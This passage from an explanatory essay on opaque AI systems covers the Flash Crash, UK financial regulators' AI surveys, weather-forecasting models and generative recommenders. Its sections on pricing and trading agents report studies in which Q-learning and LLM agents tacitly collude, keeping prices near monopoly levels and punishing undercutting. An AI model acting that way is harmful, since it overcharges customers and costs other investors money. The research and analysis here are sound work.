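Even with such records, people still dispute the cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the order as legitimate hedging and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini trading. The timing also fits the official account poorly, because the program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival studies, including one that found abnormal order patterns hours before the crash and another that argues that the usual link between E-Mini prices and share prices broke down. The data firm Nanex claimed that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but two academics found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do.

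People never fully understood markets made up of human traders either. The official report gives a plausible chain of events, but investigators worked it out afterwards, which is a weaker kind of understanding than being able to predict where a system will fail.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The sell rule stayed the same all afternoon, whereas the pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) change with experience. Several of these algorithms competed in a simulated market, where each repeatedly set its own firm's price and could not communicate with the others.

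The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry gives the long-run value of charging a certain price after a certain recent history. After every round the algorithm updates one entry:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)*

α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If the old estimate is 100, α is 0.1, the profit is 30, δ is 0.95 and the best next estimate is 90, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × 115.5 = 101.55. The algorithm occasionally tries a random price to test its effect. The table is easy to inspect because every number in it has a meaning.

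Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused this market and published its details. With two firms and a production cost of 1 per unit, firm A's sales are:

*units sold by A = 100 × a / (a + b + 1), where a = e^((2 − A's price)/0.25) and b = e^((2 − B's price)/0.25)*

The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per round:

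| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A undercuts B | 1.65 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

Both firms do well at 1.92, but each could do better for a while by undercutting the other. If both give in to this temptation, prices fall to 1.47, where neither gains by changing its price alone. Economists can therefore measure collusion by how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

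*profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

A result of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the firms earn as much as a single owner would.

Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one algorithm undercut the others, they punished it by lowering their prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high level, though nobody had programmed them to do this. In the example above, one round of undercutting gains A about 7, but each later round at competitive prices costs it about 11, so undercutting loses money overall. The result also held when firms had different costs, when there were more firms and when demand was uncertain.

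A firm's engineer could print out the whole table and see that high prices have high estimated values. But the engineer couldn't have derived those values from the firm's own code, because they depend on which rivals the algorithm learned against.

Critics doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. As Fish and colleagues recount, Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit a firm that uses it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that small design choices, such as how often an algorithm tries random prices, can change the outcome.

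There is less evidence from real markets, but it gives some cause for concern. *Institutional AI*, a paper on governing such agents, cites research finding that automatic pricing programs are widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is between bots. In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. Those stations may not have used anything like Q-learning, but the finding suggests that the combination of algorithms mattered more than any one of them.

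### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training period in the market because it is already trained. Fish and colleagues gave each of two firms an agent based on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its production cost, a history of up to 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

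The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher under the first, and profits were close to a monopoly's. Under the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, a profit gain of about 55%. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without suspecting that it would affect prices.

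To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had with its original notes. This experiment is better evidence than the model's own explanations, but the researchers still don't know what in its training makes it avoid price wars.

The paper's August 2026 version adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2, a much newer and more capable model, using the first set of instructions. The problem persisted, with an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.2, a gain of about 43%.

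Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical models, which may favour collusion. Keppo and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the pairing. They made an agent "patient" or "short-sighted" by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
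| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The same model with the same instructions charges 36% too much in one market and 3% too much in another. Standard competition theory would predict some of this pattern, but not the rise in overcharging from two sellers to three. A firm that tested a single agent before buying it would see none of this.

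Changing the market may reduce collusion more than changing the agent does. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the same effect. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when the simulation deducted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, and adding a competitor that behaved randomly lowered them further. All of these markets are far simpler than real ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what shoppers would pay.

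### Simulated traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for the same behaviour in financial markets. They worked out in theory when informed traders could collude, then replaced the traders with learning algorithms. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, says the algorithms use Q-learning in a repeated version of a standard trading model from 1985.

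In models of this kind, traders with private information move the price against themselves when they trade. Suppose a share costs £100, two traders know that it is worth £110, and each share they buy raises the price by 10p. If they compete, each buys about 33 shares, the price rises to £106.67 and each makes £111. If each holds back and buys only 25, the price rises to £105 and each makes £125. Either could then make about £141 by buying 37 or 38 while the other still buys 25. Holding back is therefore more profitable only if both keep doing it. It also makes the market price less accurate, because the price moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two-thirds.

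The simulated traders did hold back, and they earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues identified two mechanisms. When others do little random trading, the algorithms trade cautiously until the price suggests that someone has traded aggressively, then do the same. Under other conditions, they learn badly. An algorithm that loses money on a large trade through bad luck may stop trying large trades, even if these would be profitable on average. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity", and Fortune (2025) quotes Goldstein as saying that it benefits the bots in the long run.

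Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. He has a point about the word, especially where the cause is poor learning, but other investors lose the same amount whatever it is called. Anyone who wants to prevent that loss needs to know which mechanism is causing it, and the traders' profits alone don't show that. Dou and colleagues could tell the two mechanisms apart because they controlled the whole simulation. A regulator watching a real exchange would find this much harder, though the problem may not be pressing while most financial firms still don't let AI agents trade on their own.

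### Why a count of systems misses this

If the garden-tool firm adds the pricing rule for shears to its original four systems, the share of its systems that are opaque falls from 25% to 20%. By this measure the firm understands its systems better, even though the new rule drives the price of shears above £4,000.

Counting opaque systems can also overstate how much people fail to understand. In the market with five language models, every seller is opaque, but the price ends up within 3% of what a textbook formula gives, so an economist could predict it fairly well without knowing how the models work inside. The share of systems that are opaque can therefore be higher or lower than the share of the whole that people fail to understand.

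Counting the decisions or money that pass through each system, instead of counting systems, still wouldn't show how one system reacts to another or whether systems are likely to fail together. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warn in *AI and Systemic Risk* that when many financial firms use similar models, they may end up with the same exposures and amplify one another's reactions. Suppose ten lenders each use an opaque model that goes badly wrong on 1% of days. A survey would count ten opaque systems whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, all ten systems fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If the lenders all rent the same model and it fails for all of them at once, this happens three or four times a year.

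To find out how a group of systems behaves, researchers have to study them together, for instance by removing one and seeing what changes. Fish and colleagues could do this by resetting their market to an earlier round. Surveys of AI use generally record what each organisation runs, so their figures cover individual systems but not how those systems interact.

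## How much of the AI in use is opaque, and how has the mix changed?

No statistic measures how much of any economy runs on opaque systems, whether by number of systems, number of decisions or monetary value. Statisticians would need to know which automated systems organisations run, what method each uses, and how many decisions or how much money each handles. Surveys usually collect much less. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), for example, covers how businesses adopt AI, what holds them back and what effects it has. Adoption figures alone don't show how opaque the systems are, because a firm that has adopted AI could be running anything from a small decision tree to a large language model.

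The closest evidence comes from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. The 2024 and 2026 surveys give some idea of which kinds of AI the firms use. Finance probably isn't typical of the economy. Banks have more data than most businesses, which may speed up their use of opaque systems, but regulators expect them to check their models, which may slow it down.

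### UK finance in 2024

The 2024 survey was answered by 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Gradient-boosted trees made up 32% of their use cases, according to the Bank of England. Transformers, the family of neural networks that includes today's large language models, came second with 10%. The rest were a fairly even mix of random forests (which average many decision trees), single decision trees, linear models, older kinds of neural network, clustering methods, and third-party or proprietary models.

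Firms in the survey also reported that 17% of use cases relied on foundation models. That is more than the 10% they classed as transformers, even though almost all foundation models are transformers. One likely reason is that some firms classed rented language models as "third-party or proprietary" instead.

The opaque share of use cases was therefore at least 17%. The exact share depends mainly on how one classifies boosted trees, which fall between well understood and opaque. Counting all of them as opaque raises the share to 49%, and the older neural networks would add a little more. It would be fair to conclude either that a sixth of the AI in UK finance was opaque or that more than half was.

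The share also varies widely around the 17% average, depending on the department. Foundation models made up 29% of use cases in legal teams and 28% in human resources. Operations and IT had 22% of all use cases and around 30% of foundation-model use cases, so foundation models made up about 23% of their use cases (0.30 × 0.17 / 0.22).

Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. These answers mostly concern whether a system is opaque to its user. If "complete" understanding includes a model's inner workings, a firm could truthfully claim it for scorecards and small decision trees, but not for a rented language model.

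Many firms may have had a looser standard in mind. Among those using AI, 81% used some method of explaining its outputs. The most popular method ranks the inputs by how much they matter overall, and the second most popular is the averaging method described in the example of the refused roof loan. Firms can apply both to a model that nobody understands, so a firm can use them and still not know where the model will fail.

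### Weighting the systems by importance

Counting use cases gives a tool that tidies meeting notes the same weight as a model that sets insurance premiums. The 2024 survey partly corrects for this, because firms rated each use case's materiality as low, medium or high. They could consider how many customers or how much money a model affected, how much it mattered to business decisions, and how it could affect the firm's finances.

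Firms rated 16% of all use cases high, but only 12% of those with foundation models. The foundation models' share of the high-materiality use cases was therefore:

*0.17 × 0.12 / 0.16 ≈ 0.13, or 13%*

The same calculation works for the other two ratings. For every 1,000 use cases, the figures come out as follows:

| Materiality | All use cases | With foundation models | Foundation models' share |
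|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 620 | 121 | 19% |
| Medium | 220 | 29 | 13% |
| High | 160 | 20 | 13% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **170** | **17%** |

Firms gave foundation models somewhat less important work than other systems. They rated 12% of their foundation model use cases as high-materiality, compared with about 17% of their other use cases (140 out of 830). A quarter of the high-materiality foundation model use cases were in operations and IT, and 18% were in retail banking.

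The 13% isn't a share of economic value. Each firm applied the ratings in its own way, and two use cases rated "high" may differ a hundredfold in the money they affect. The Bank's results also don't show the materiality ratings for boosted trees. If firms used boosted trees mainly for credit, fraud and pricing, as seems likely, they may have made up a larger share of the important work than their 32% of use cases suggests.

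### UK finance in 2026

The Bank and the FCA published their next survey on 26 October 2026. Generative AI now accounted for 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of the results. The main figures from the two surveys are:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
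| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026), share of total | 17% | 56% |
| Rated high in materiality | 16% | About 7% |
| Supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Supplied by third parties, among those rated high | 35% | 53% |
| In operations and IT | About 22% | About 31% |

The respondents changed between the 17% and 56% figures in the third row, so the figures don't show a simple rise. *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that the regulators themselves advised caution about comparisons for this reason. The survey was also voluntary (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer.

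The unit also changed from use cases in 2024 to systems in 2026, and one system can serve several use cases. The 2024 figure covers foundation models, while the 2026 figure covers generative AI. These categories overlap, but a bank might use a foundation model only to sort complaints into categories, which arguably generates nothing. The 2026 figure therefore probably understates the use of foundation models slightly, so this difference can't explain the rise.

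A few large firms could have moved the figure a long way. The ten respondents with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every one of their systems was generative. Generative AI would still be 23% of everybody else's systems:

*(56 − 43) / (100 − 43) ≈ 0.23*

This is still higher than the 17% for all firms in 2024, though the units again differ. The direction of the change therefore seems fairly reliable, but its size is not.

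### Were the new systems replacements?

The materiality ratings suggest that firms were not discarding their scorecards and boosted trees, even though the generative share rose so much. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that the share of systems rated high-materiality fell from 16% to around 7%, although their number rose. Both can be true only if the total number of systems grew by a factor of at least 16/7, or about 2.3.

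So for every 100 use cases that firms reported in 2024, they reported at least 229 systems in 2026. At least 128 of those (56%) were generative and at least 101 were not, compared with 17 and 83 in 2024. The number of non-generative systems therefore seems to have grown too, and generative AI became the majority mainly because firms added so much of it.

This is rough because the two surveys covered different firms and counted different units. A larger sample may not explain the growth, since most of the detailed 2026 results come from the 105 firms that answered in full, according to the legal directory Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), compared with 118 firms in 2024. The totals also don't show whether firms retired some older systems while adding others elsewhere.

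Most of the growth was probably in large firms. In 2024, 56% of the firms using AI had ten or fewer use cases, and firms expected that share to drop to 31% within three years. In 2026, almost half of firms still reported ten or fewer systems, although the total number of systems had at least doubled.

Repeating the weighting by importance for 2026 would require the share of generative systems that firms rated high, which does not appear in the published accounts of the survey. Two reasonable guesses give very different answers. In 2024, a foundation model was about 0.71 times as likely as another system to get a high rating (12% against 17%). If that was still true of generative AI in 2026, its share of the high-materiality systems was:

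*(0.56 × 0.71) / (0.56 × 0.71 + 0.44) ≈ 0.47, or 47%*

But if firms instead still rated 17% of their non-generative systems high, those systems alone would make up 0.44 × 0.17, or about 7.5%, of all systems. That is slightly more than the 7% that got a high rating altogether, so no generative systems could have been rated high. The truth probably lies between the two cases, but that still leaves a range from almost none of the important systems to almost half.

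If the true figure is near the lower end, UK finance uses many opaque AI tools alongside its important models, but their failure would mostly be a nuisance. If it is near the upper end, banks and insurers rely on generative AI for a large part of the work that could seriously harm them or their customers.

### How much firms let AI agents do

Among the firms that answered the 2026 survey in full, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Most firms, however, gave their agents little freedom to act on their own.

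DIGIT reports that four-fifths of the 105 firms used agents to support people's decisions, and 46% had agents that could carry out actions within fixed rules. In 22% of firms, agents had conditional autonomy, meaning they needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement.

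The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote code. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate with customers automatically, or 34% including planned agents. For sensitive actions, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, the figure was at most 9%, even including agents planned for the coming year.

The 2024 survey also has a 2% figure, but it measures use cases rather than firms. Firms said that 2% of their use cases made decisions fully autonomously, and that 55% had at least some automated decision-making. The 2026 figure is the share of firms with any broadly autonomous agent. A firm with 300 agents would count if one of them was broadly autonomous, so the share of agents that are broadly autonomous could be far below 2%. The fully autonomous use cases in 2024 were not necessarily opaque, since a scorecard that approves small loans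 automatically would also count.

Neither survey measures how closely people review an agent's recommendations. The regulators' figures describe the authority that firms have formally given to agents, and in practice the agents probably have at least that much.

### How well firms know the systems they rent

The 2026 survey separated systems that firms had built from those they had bought, which made its question about understanding more useful than the previous survey's. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, only 24% did so for third-party systems.

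Eighty-one percent of firms relied on vendors' assurances and on contracts. Wraight applies this figure to third-party systems in general, but Legal 500 applies it only to those that firms rated highly material. If Legal 500 is right, the figure is more worrying, because firms are taking suppliers' word even about the systems that matter most to them. The 24% and the 81% add up to more than 100%, so some firms probably rely on both kinds of assurance.

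Third-party systems have also taken on more of the important work. In 2024, firms gave them a high rating about as often as they gave it to AI in general. In 2026 they supplied 39% of all systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones. With about 7% of all systems rated high, this works out as follows:

| | Calculation | Share rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party systems | 0.07 × 0.53 / 0.39 | About 9.5% |
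| Systems built by the firm | 0.07 × 0.47 / 0.61 | About 5.4% |

Third-party systems, which firms understand less well, were thus nearly twice as likely to be important as systems the firms had built themselves. Some of these third-party systems may be older ones, such as credit bureau scores, that their suppliers fully understand. The survey figures measure how much AI is opaque to its users, so they don't directly show how much is opaque to everyone.

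The 77% should also be interpreted carefully. A bank's engineers may write all the software around a rented language model, choose the documents it receives and test it for months. They could then honestly claim deep technical understanding of the product, even though the model inside it remains opaque.

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions about AI with banks and insurers, under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. The way firms traditionally check a model before using it depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants found that this "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex AI. They suggested relying more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

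Many firms don't yet follow that suggestion. Among those that answered the 2026 survey in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and similar proportions reported reviewing them periodically or testing them for leaks. Checks before a system goes live were more common. Prioritising those checks would make sense for a rule engine, but a rented language model needs more checking after it goes live because its supplier can change it.

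The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the group, which advises the Bank, said they had limited information about how suppliers design their models, when they update them and how performance changes as a result. Updates often arrive at short notice, and a firm that has spent six months learning where a model tends to go wrong may then have to start again.

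In the 2026 survey, 34% of firms named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI, and 40% named information security and the ability to keep services running. When asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% picked applying their usual model checks to vendors' products. These firms were buying the products anyway, so their concern about not understanding them evidently did not stop them.

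### A few suppliers behind many systems

Much of this rented AI comes from a small number of companies. The surveys measure this by the share of reported supplier relationships that belong to the three largest suppliers:

| Type of supplier | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Cloud computing | Above 73% | 73% | 79% |

The categories changed slightly. In 2026 the first row covers models that firms use over the internet through a programming interface, and the second includes other computing power. These changes can't easily explain such a large rise for models, though the new respondents may have contributed to it. The figures are shares of relationships, so a bank that sends a supplier ten million requests a day counts the same as one that sends ten.

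The global figures look similar. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. On average, each firm used about 1.7 of these three suppliers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, supplied 15% of firms. Financial regulators use the same suppliers as the firms they supervise. OpenAI was again the most common, used by 48% of regulators, although 24% used no foundation models.

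Of a thousand generative systems in UK banks, most probably rest on a handful of models, so if researchers learned to explain one of those models fully, hundreds of systems could become much better understood at once. But those systems could also all fail at once, like the ten lenders that rented the same model. In its November 2026 summary, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are deepening connections across finance through common technologies and providers.

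Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for replacing them. In 2026, 40% of firms rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one in one to three years. The Treasury has placed four cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) under the regulators' direct oversight. That oversight concerns resilience, so it may keep a service running without making the models on it easier to understand.

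### Finance elsewhere, and the US government

Other sources suggest the same trend, but they count different things. The Cambridge report describes the global financial industry as moving quickly from classical machine learning to generative AI and agents. More than 80% of firms had adopted AI to some degree, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

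The 71% that were adopting generative AI can't be compared with the UK's 56%, because it is a share of firms, not of systems. If every firm had thirty boosted-tree models and one chatbot, 100% of firms would use generative AI, but it would make up only about 3% of their systems. Figures on agents differ for similar reasons. Cambridge's 52% includes firms that were only testing agents, while the UK's 80% had deployed them. Cambridge surveyed many young technology companies from around the world, while the UK surveyed regulated firms that had volunteered to answer a long questionnaire about AI.

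The US government provides a rare list from outside finance. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, and the combined total rose from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, though part of the rise reflects NASA's reporting. A total doesn't separate opaque systems from the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a partial separation in a July 2025 report by counting generative uses at 11 agencies:

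| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative uses | 32 | 282 |
| Other uses | 539 | 828 |
| **Total** | **571** | **1,110** |
| Generative share | 6% | 25% |

Generative uses grew almost ninefold in a year, but other uses also grew, by 289, and made up slightly more than half of the total increase. As in UK finance, the agencies appear to have added generative AI to what they already had. The 2024 share of 25% is not far from the 17% that UK firms reported for foundation models that year, although government offices and banks do very different work. Some of the agencies' other uses, such as neural networks that interpret images, would also be opaque, so 25% is a minimum for the opaque share.

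### What the counts leave out

All these figures are shares of what organisations call AI. The Bank's 2024 definition was fairly broad, covering machines that simulate human intelligence by learning, making decisions or solving problems, but few people would apply it to the program that adds interest to savings accounts every night, and a factory wouldn't list its PID controllers. Suppose a bank reports 50 AI systems, of which 28 are generative, and also runs 450 ordinary programs that it doesn't report. Generative AI is then 56% of its AI but less than 6% of its automation. The second figure is closer to a measure of how much of the economy runs on systems that no one understands, but a survey that covers only AI can't supply it.

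AI inside bought software causes an error in the opposite direction. A firm might use the same expense-claims program for ten years before an update adds a language model that reads receipts. The firm signed no new contract and built nothing, so nobody adds the model to the list. In the 2024 survey, firms placed embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most. Because these models were hidden, the firms can't have known how many they had.

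The counts also don't show how many decisions or how much money each system handles. Weighting systems by either can give a quite different share, as with the garden-tool firm. A materiality rating captures some of this, but a bank might well give a "high" rating both to boosted trees that check three million card payments a day and to a language model that reviews 300 contracts.

The surveys' results also depend on what a firm treats as one system. One bank might give a single general-purpose assistant to 50,000 staff, for everything from spreadsheets to complaints, and report one generative system. Another might build 200 small tools on the same model, each for a few dozen people, and report 200. By the surveys' measure, the second bank would have far more opaque AI, although the first might well use the model more.

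## Why do organisations replace systems they understand, and where do they keep them?

UK banks and US government agencies seem mostly to have added opaque AI to the systems they already had. Outright replacement is rarer, but it shows more clearly what organisations want, because they give up a system that works and that they can at least partly explain. Weather forecasters, social media companies and carmakers have partly replaced such systems, and some have published what they gained.

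### What opaque systems offer

For many tasks, nobody can write the rules. A programmer can state which orders get free postage, but not what a cyclist looks like at dusk from every angle. People can't explain how they recognise cyclists, but they can label photographs to train a neural network.

Even when people could write the rules, a general model may be cheaper to set up. Suppose the garden-tool firm wants to sort customers' messages into twelve categories. It could pay £20,000 for a small classifier that costs £0.0001 per message to run, or spend £500 on instructions for a rented language model that costs £0.002 per message. The classifier becomes the cheaper choice only after:

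*(20,000 − 500) / (0.002 − 0.0001) ≈ 10.3 million messages*

The firm gets 28,000 messages a month, so recovering the £20,000 would take about 30 years. A bank with ten million messages a month would recover it in a little over a month. The prices are invented, but they show why small firms rent. The language model can also write product descriptions, which the classifier can't.

Financial firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance similarly reported using generative AI and agents more widely than supervised learning, the usual way to train a model for a single task. The researchers suggest this may be because suppliers' packaged products take less engineering. Just over half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI.

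Competition adds to the pressure to replace systems that companies understand, especially where they can measure small gains. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, typically releases a new model to all users if it lengthens their time in the app by 0.1%, according to *PSG* (2026), a paper on how the app orders its videos. Such a test doesn't measure how easy the model is to explain.

### Weather forecasts without the physics

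The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its established model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), covers the globe with a grid of points 9 km apart and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere changes. Each forecast needs an estimate of the present weather, which ECMWF makes by combining an earlier short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and other sources.

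The newer Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the same estimate but uses a neural network instead of the physics. ECMWF (2026) trained the latest version on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, then on analyses from 2018 to 2024. The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next, reaching day 15 in 60 steps.

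ECMWF has run a single-forecast version of AIFS, its machine-learned weather model, since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reports that the ensemble beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature. ECMWF evaluated its own model, but forecasts are unusually easy to check because they can be compared with the actual weather a few days later.

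The learned ensemble works on a coarser grid of about 31 km. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first learned models also tended to produce weather that was too smooth and lacked small features. Training can cause this. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 40 mm in both towns, so its total squared error averages (0 + 3,200)/2 = 1,600. A forecast of 20 mm for both towns is never right, but its total squared error is always 800. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours moderate rain everywhere. ECMWF trains the ensemble with a different measure that scores the forecasts as a group, so one forecast can put the storm in the first town and another can put it in the second.

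When the physics model goes wrong, scientists can look for the part responsible. According to ECMWF, the model's May 2026 upgrade reduced known problems with forecasting sudden, heavy, local rain. Scientists don't completely understand this model either, because clouds smaller than a grid cell need approximations that are tuned to match observations. In AIFS, they can see the wind, temperature and moisture at every step, but they can't point to the part that handles rain or say why the network moved a storm north. They can retrain it or restrict its outputs, as ECMWF does by keeping some variables within physical bounds.

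AIFS still depends on the physics model, which supplies the starting conditions for every forecast. ECMWF used no direct observations to train the latest ensemble. When ECMWF prepared the 2026 upgrade of the physics model, the existing learned ensemble did worse on the new data, so ECMWF had to retrain it and launch it on the same day as the upgrade, 12 May. Its roadmap, ECMWF (2026), still includes new versions of the physics model. Pinnington (2026) describes networks that some ECMWF researchers are developing to forecast directly from observations. If these succeed, they could remove much of AIFS's dependence on the physics model.

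### Feeds that rank themselves

The easiest social media feed to explain is a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. X, formerly Twitter, has both a chronological feed and one ranked by an algorithm. In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier research that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect, so nobody could have inferred X's result from Meta's.

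X's ranking system at that time relied on hundreds of features that engineers had designed, according to the newsletter helloai. People could also read the weights. A user's report of a post counted about −369, while a reply that the author engaged with counted +75, so one report cancelled out almost five such replies. A neural network already estimated how likely each reaction was, as the company explained when it published the code, but engineers chose most of the network's inputs.

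X (2026) has since removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A transformer adapted from its Grok language model takes in what a user has liked, shared and replied to, and estimates 15 probabilities for each post, such as the chance that the user will reply or block the author. A formula then combines them:

*score = sum of (weight × probability) over all 15 reactions*

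Fixed rules still remove duplicates and posts from blocked accounts, and stop one author from filling the feed. An engineer can see that a post came top because the model predicted a reply, but no longer has a list of designed features to help explain that prediction. X's description gives no measurements of the feed before and after the change. LexisNexis reports that users complained of their posts reaching fewer people and of more low-quality content in the feed, but almost any change in ranking leaves some people worse off.

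Kuaishou has published much more about its results. Its traditional recommender worked in stages. The early stages picked candidates from a vast stock of videos, and later ones ranked them. Along the way, the system applied hundreds of goals that sometimes conflicted. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that does the whole job. Each video gets a three-part code that runs from coarse to fine, so similar videos tend to share the first parts. The model then writes the codes of videos a user might like, much as a language model writes words.

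Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of its traffic. On its own, OneRec kept people in the main app about as long as the old pipeline did. When a second model chose among its suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. Since users spend over two hours a day in the main app, 0.54% is about 39 seconds per user per day. OneRec cost 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline, because the old pipeline used more than half of its computing resources to store data and move it between stages.

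Without extra filtering, OneRec also showed far more videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repackage other people's clips. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos during training, and the videos' exposure fell by 9.59% while viewing time held steady. They could do this without knowing what in the model had favoured such clips. They also described their way of scoring recommendations as "still very rudimentary", a weakness that matters more when a single model optimises that score from start to finish.

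In 2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds and all of them in its local-services business. By February 2026 OneRec's second version was the standard system in two major settings, according to *PIT* (2026). But in July the main app still used a separate stage to put videos in their final order. Tencent, another Chinese company, has been more cautious. *TGR* (2026) describes adding a generative model to Tencent's system as one more source of candidates for the existing ranking stages and business rules to process.

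Complete replacement does seem possible. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports a test on a large music service that used more than 15 systems to find about 10,000 candidates for each request, then two more to rank them. In the test, a single model did all of this for 8% of users and significantly increased engagement.

Sales can gain much more than viewing time. On the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, a generative recommender raised the value of sales by 25.3% over a traditional one in autumn 2026, according to *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026). It beat an earlier generative recommender by only 3.4%, so most of the gain came with the switch from traditional to generative recommendation.

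These results come from the companies' own engineers, who have little reason to publish failures. The recommenders they replaced already contained neural networks, so the companies have mostly moved from partly opaque systems to more opaque ones. Engineers could at least check which stage of the old pipeline had dropped a video, whereas a single model may have no separate stages.

### Driving without written rules

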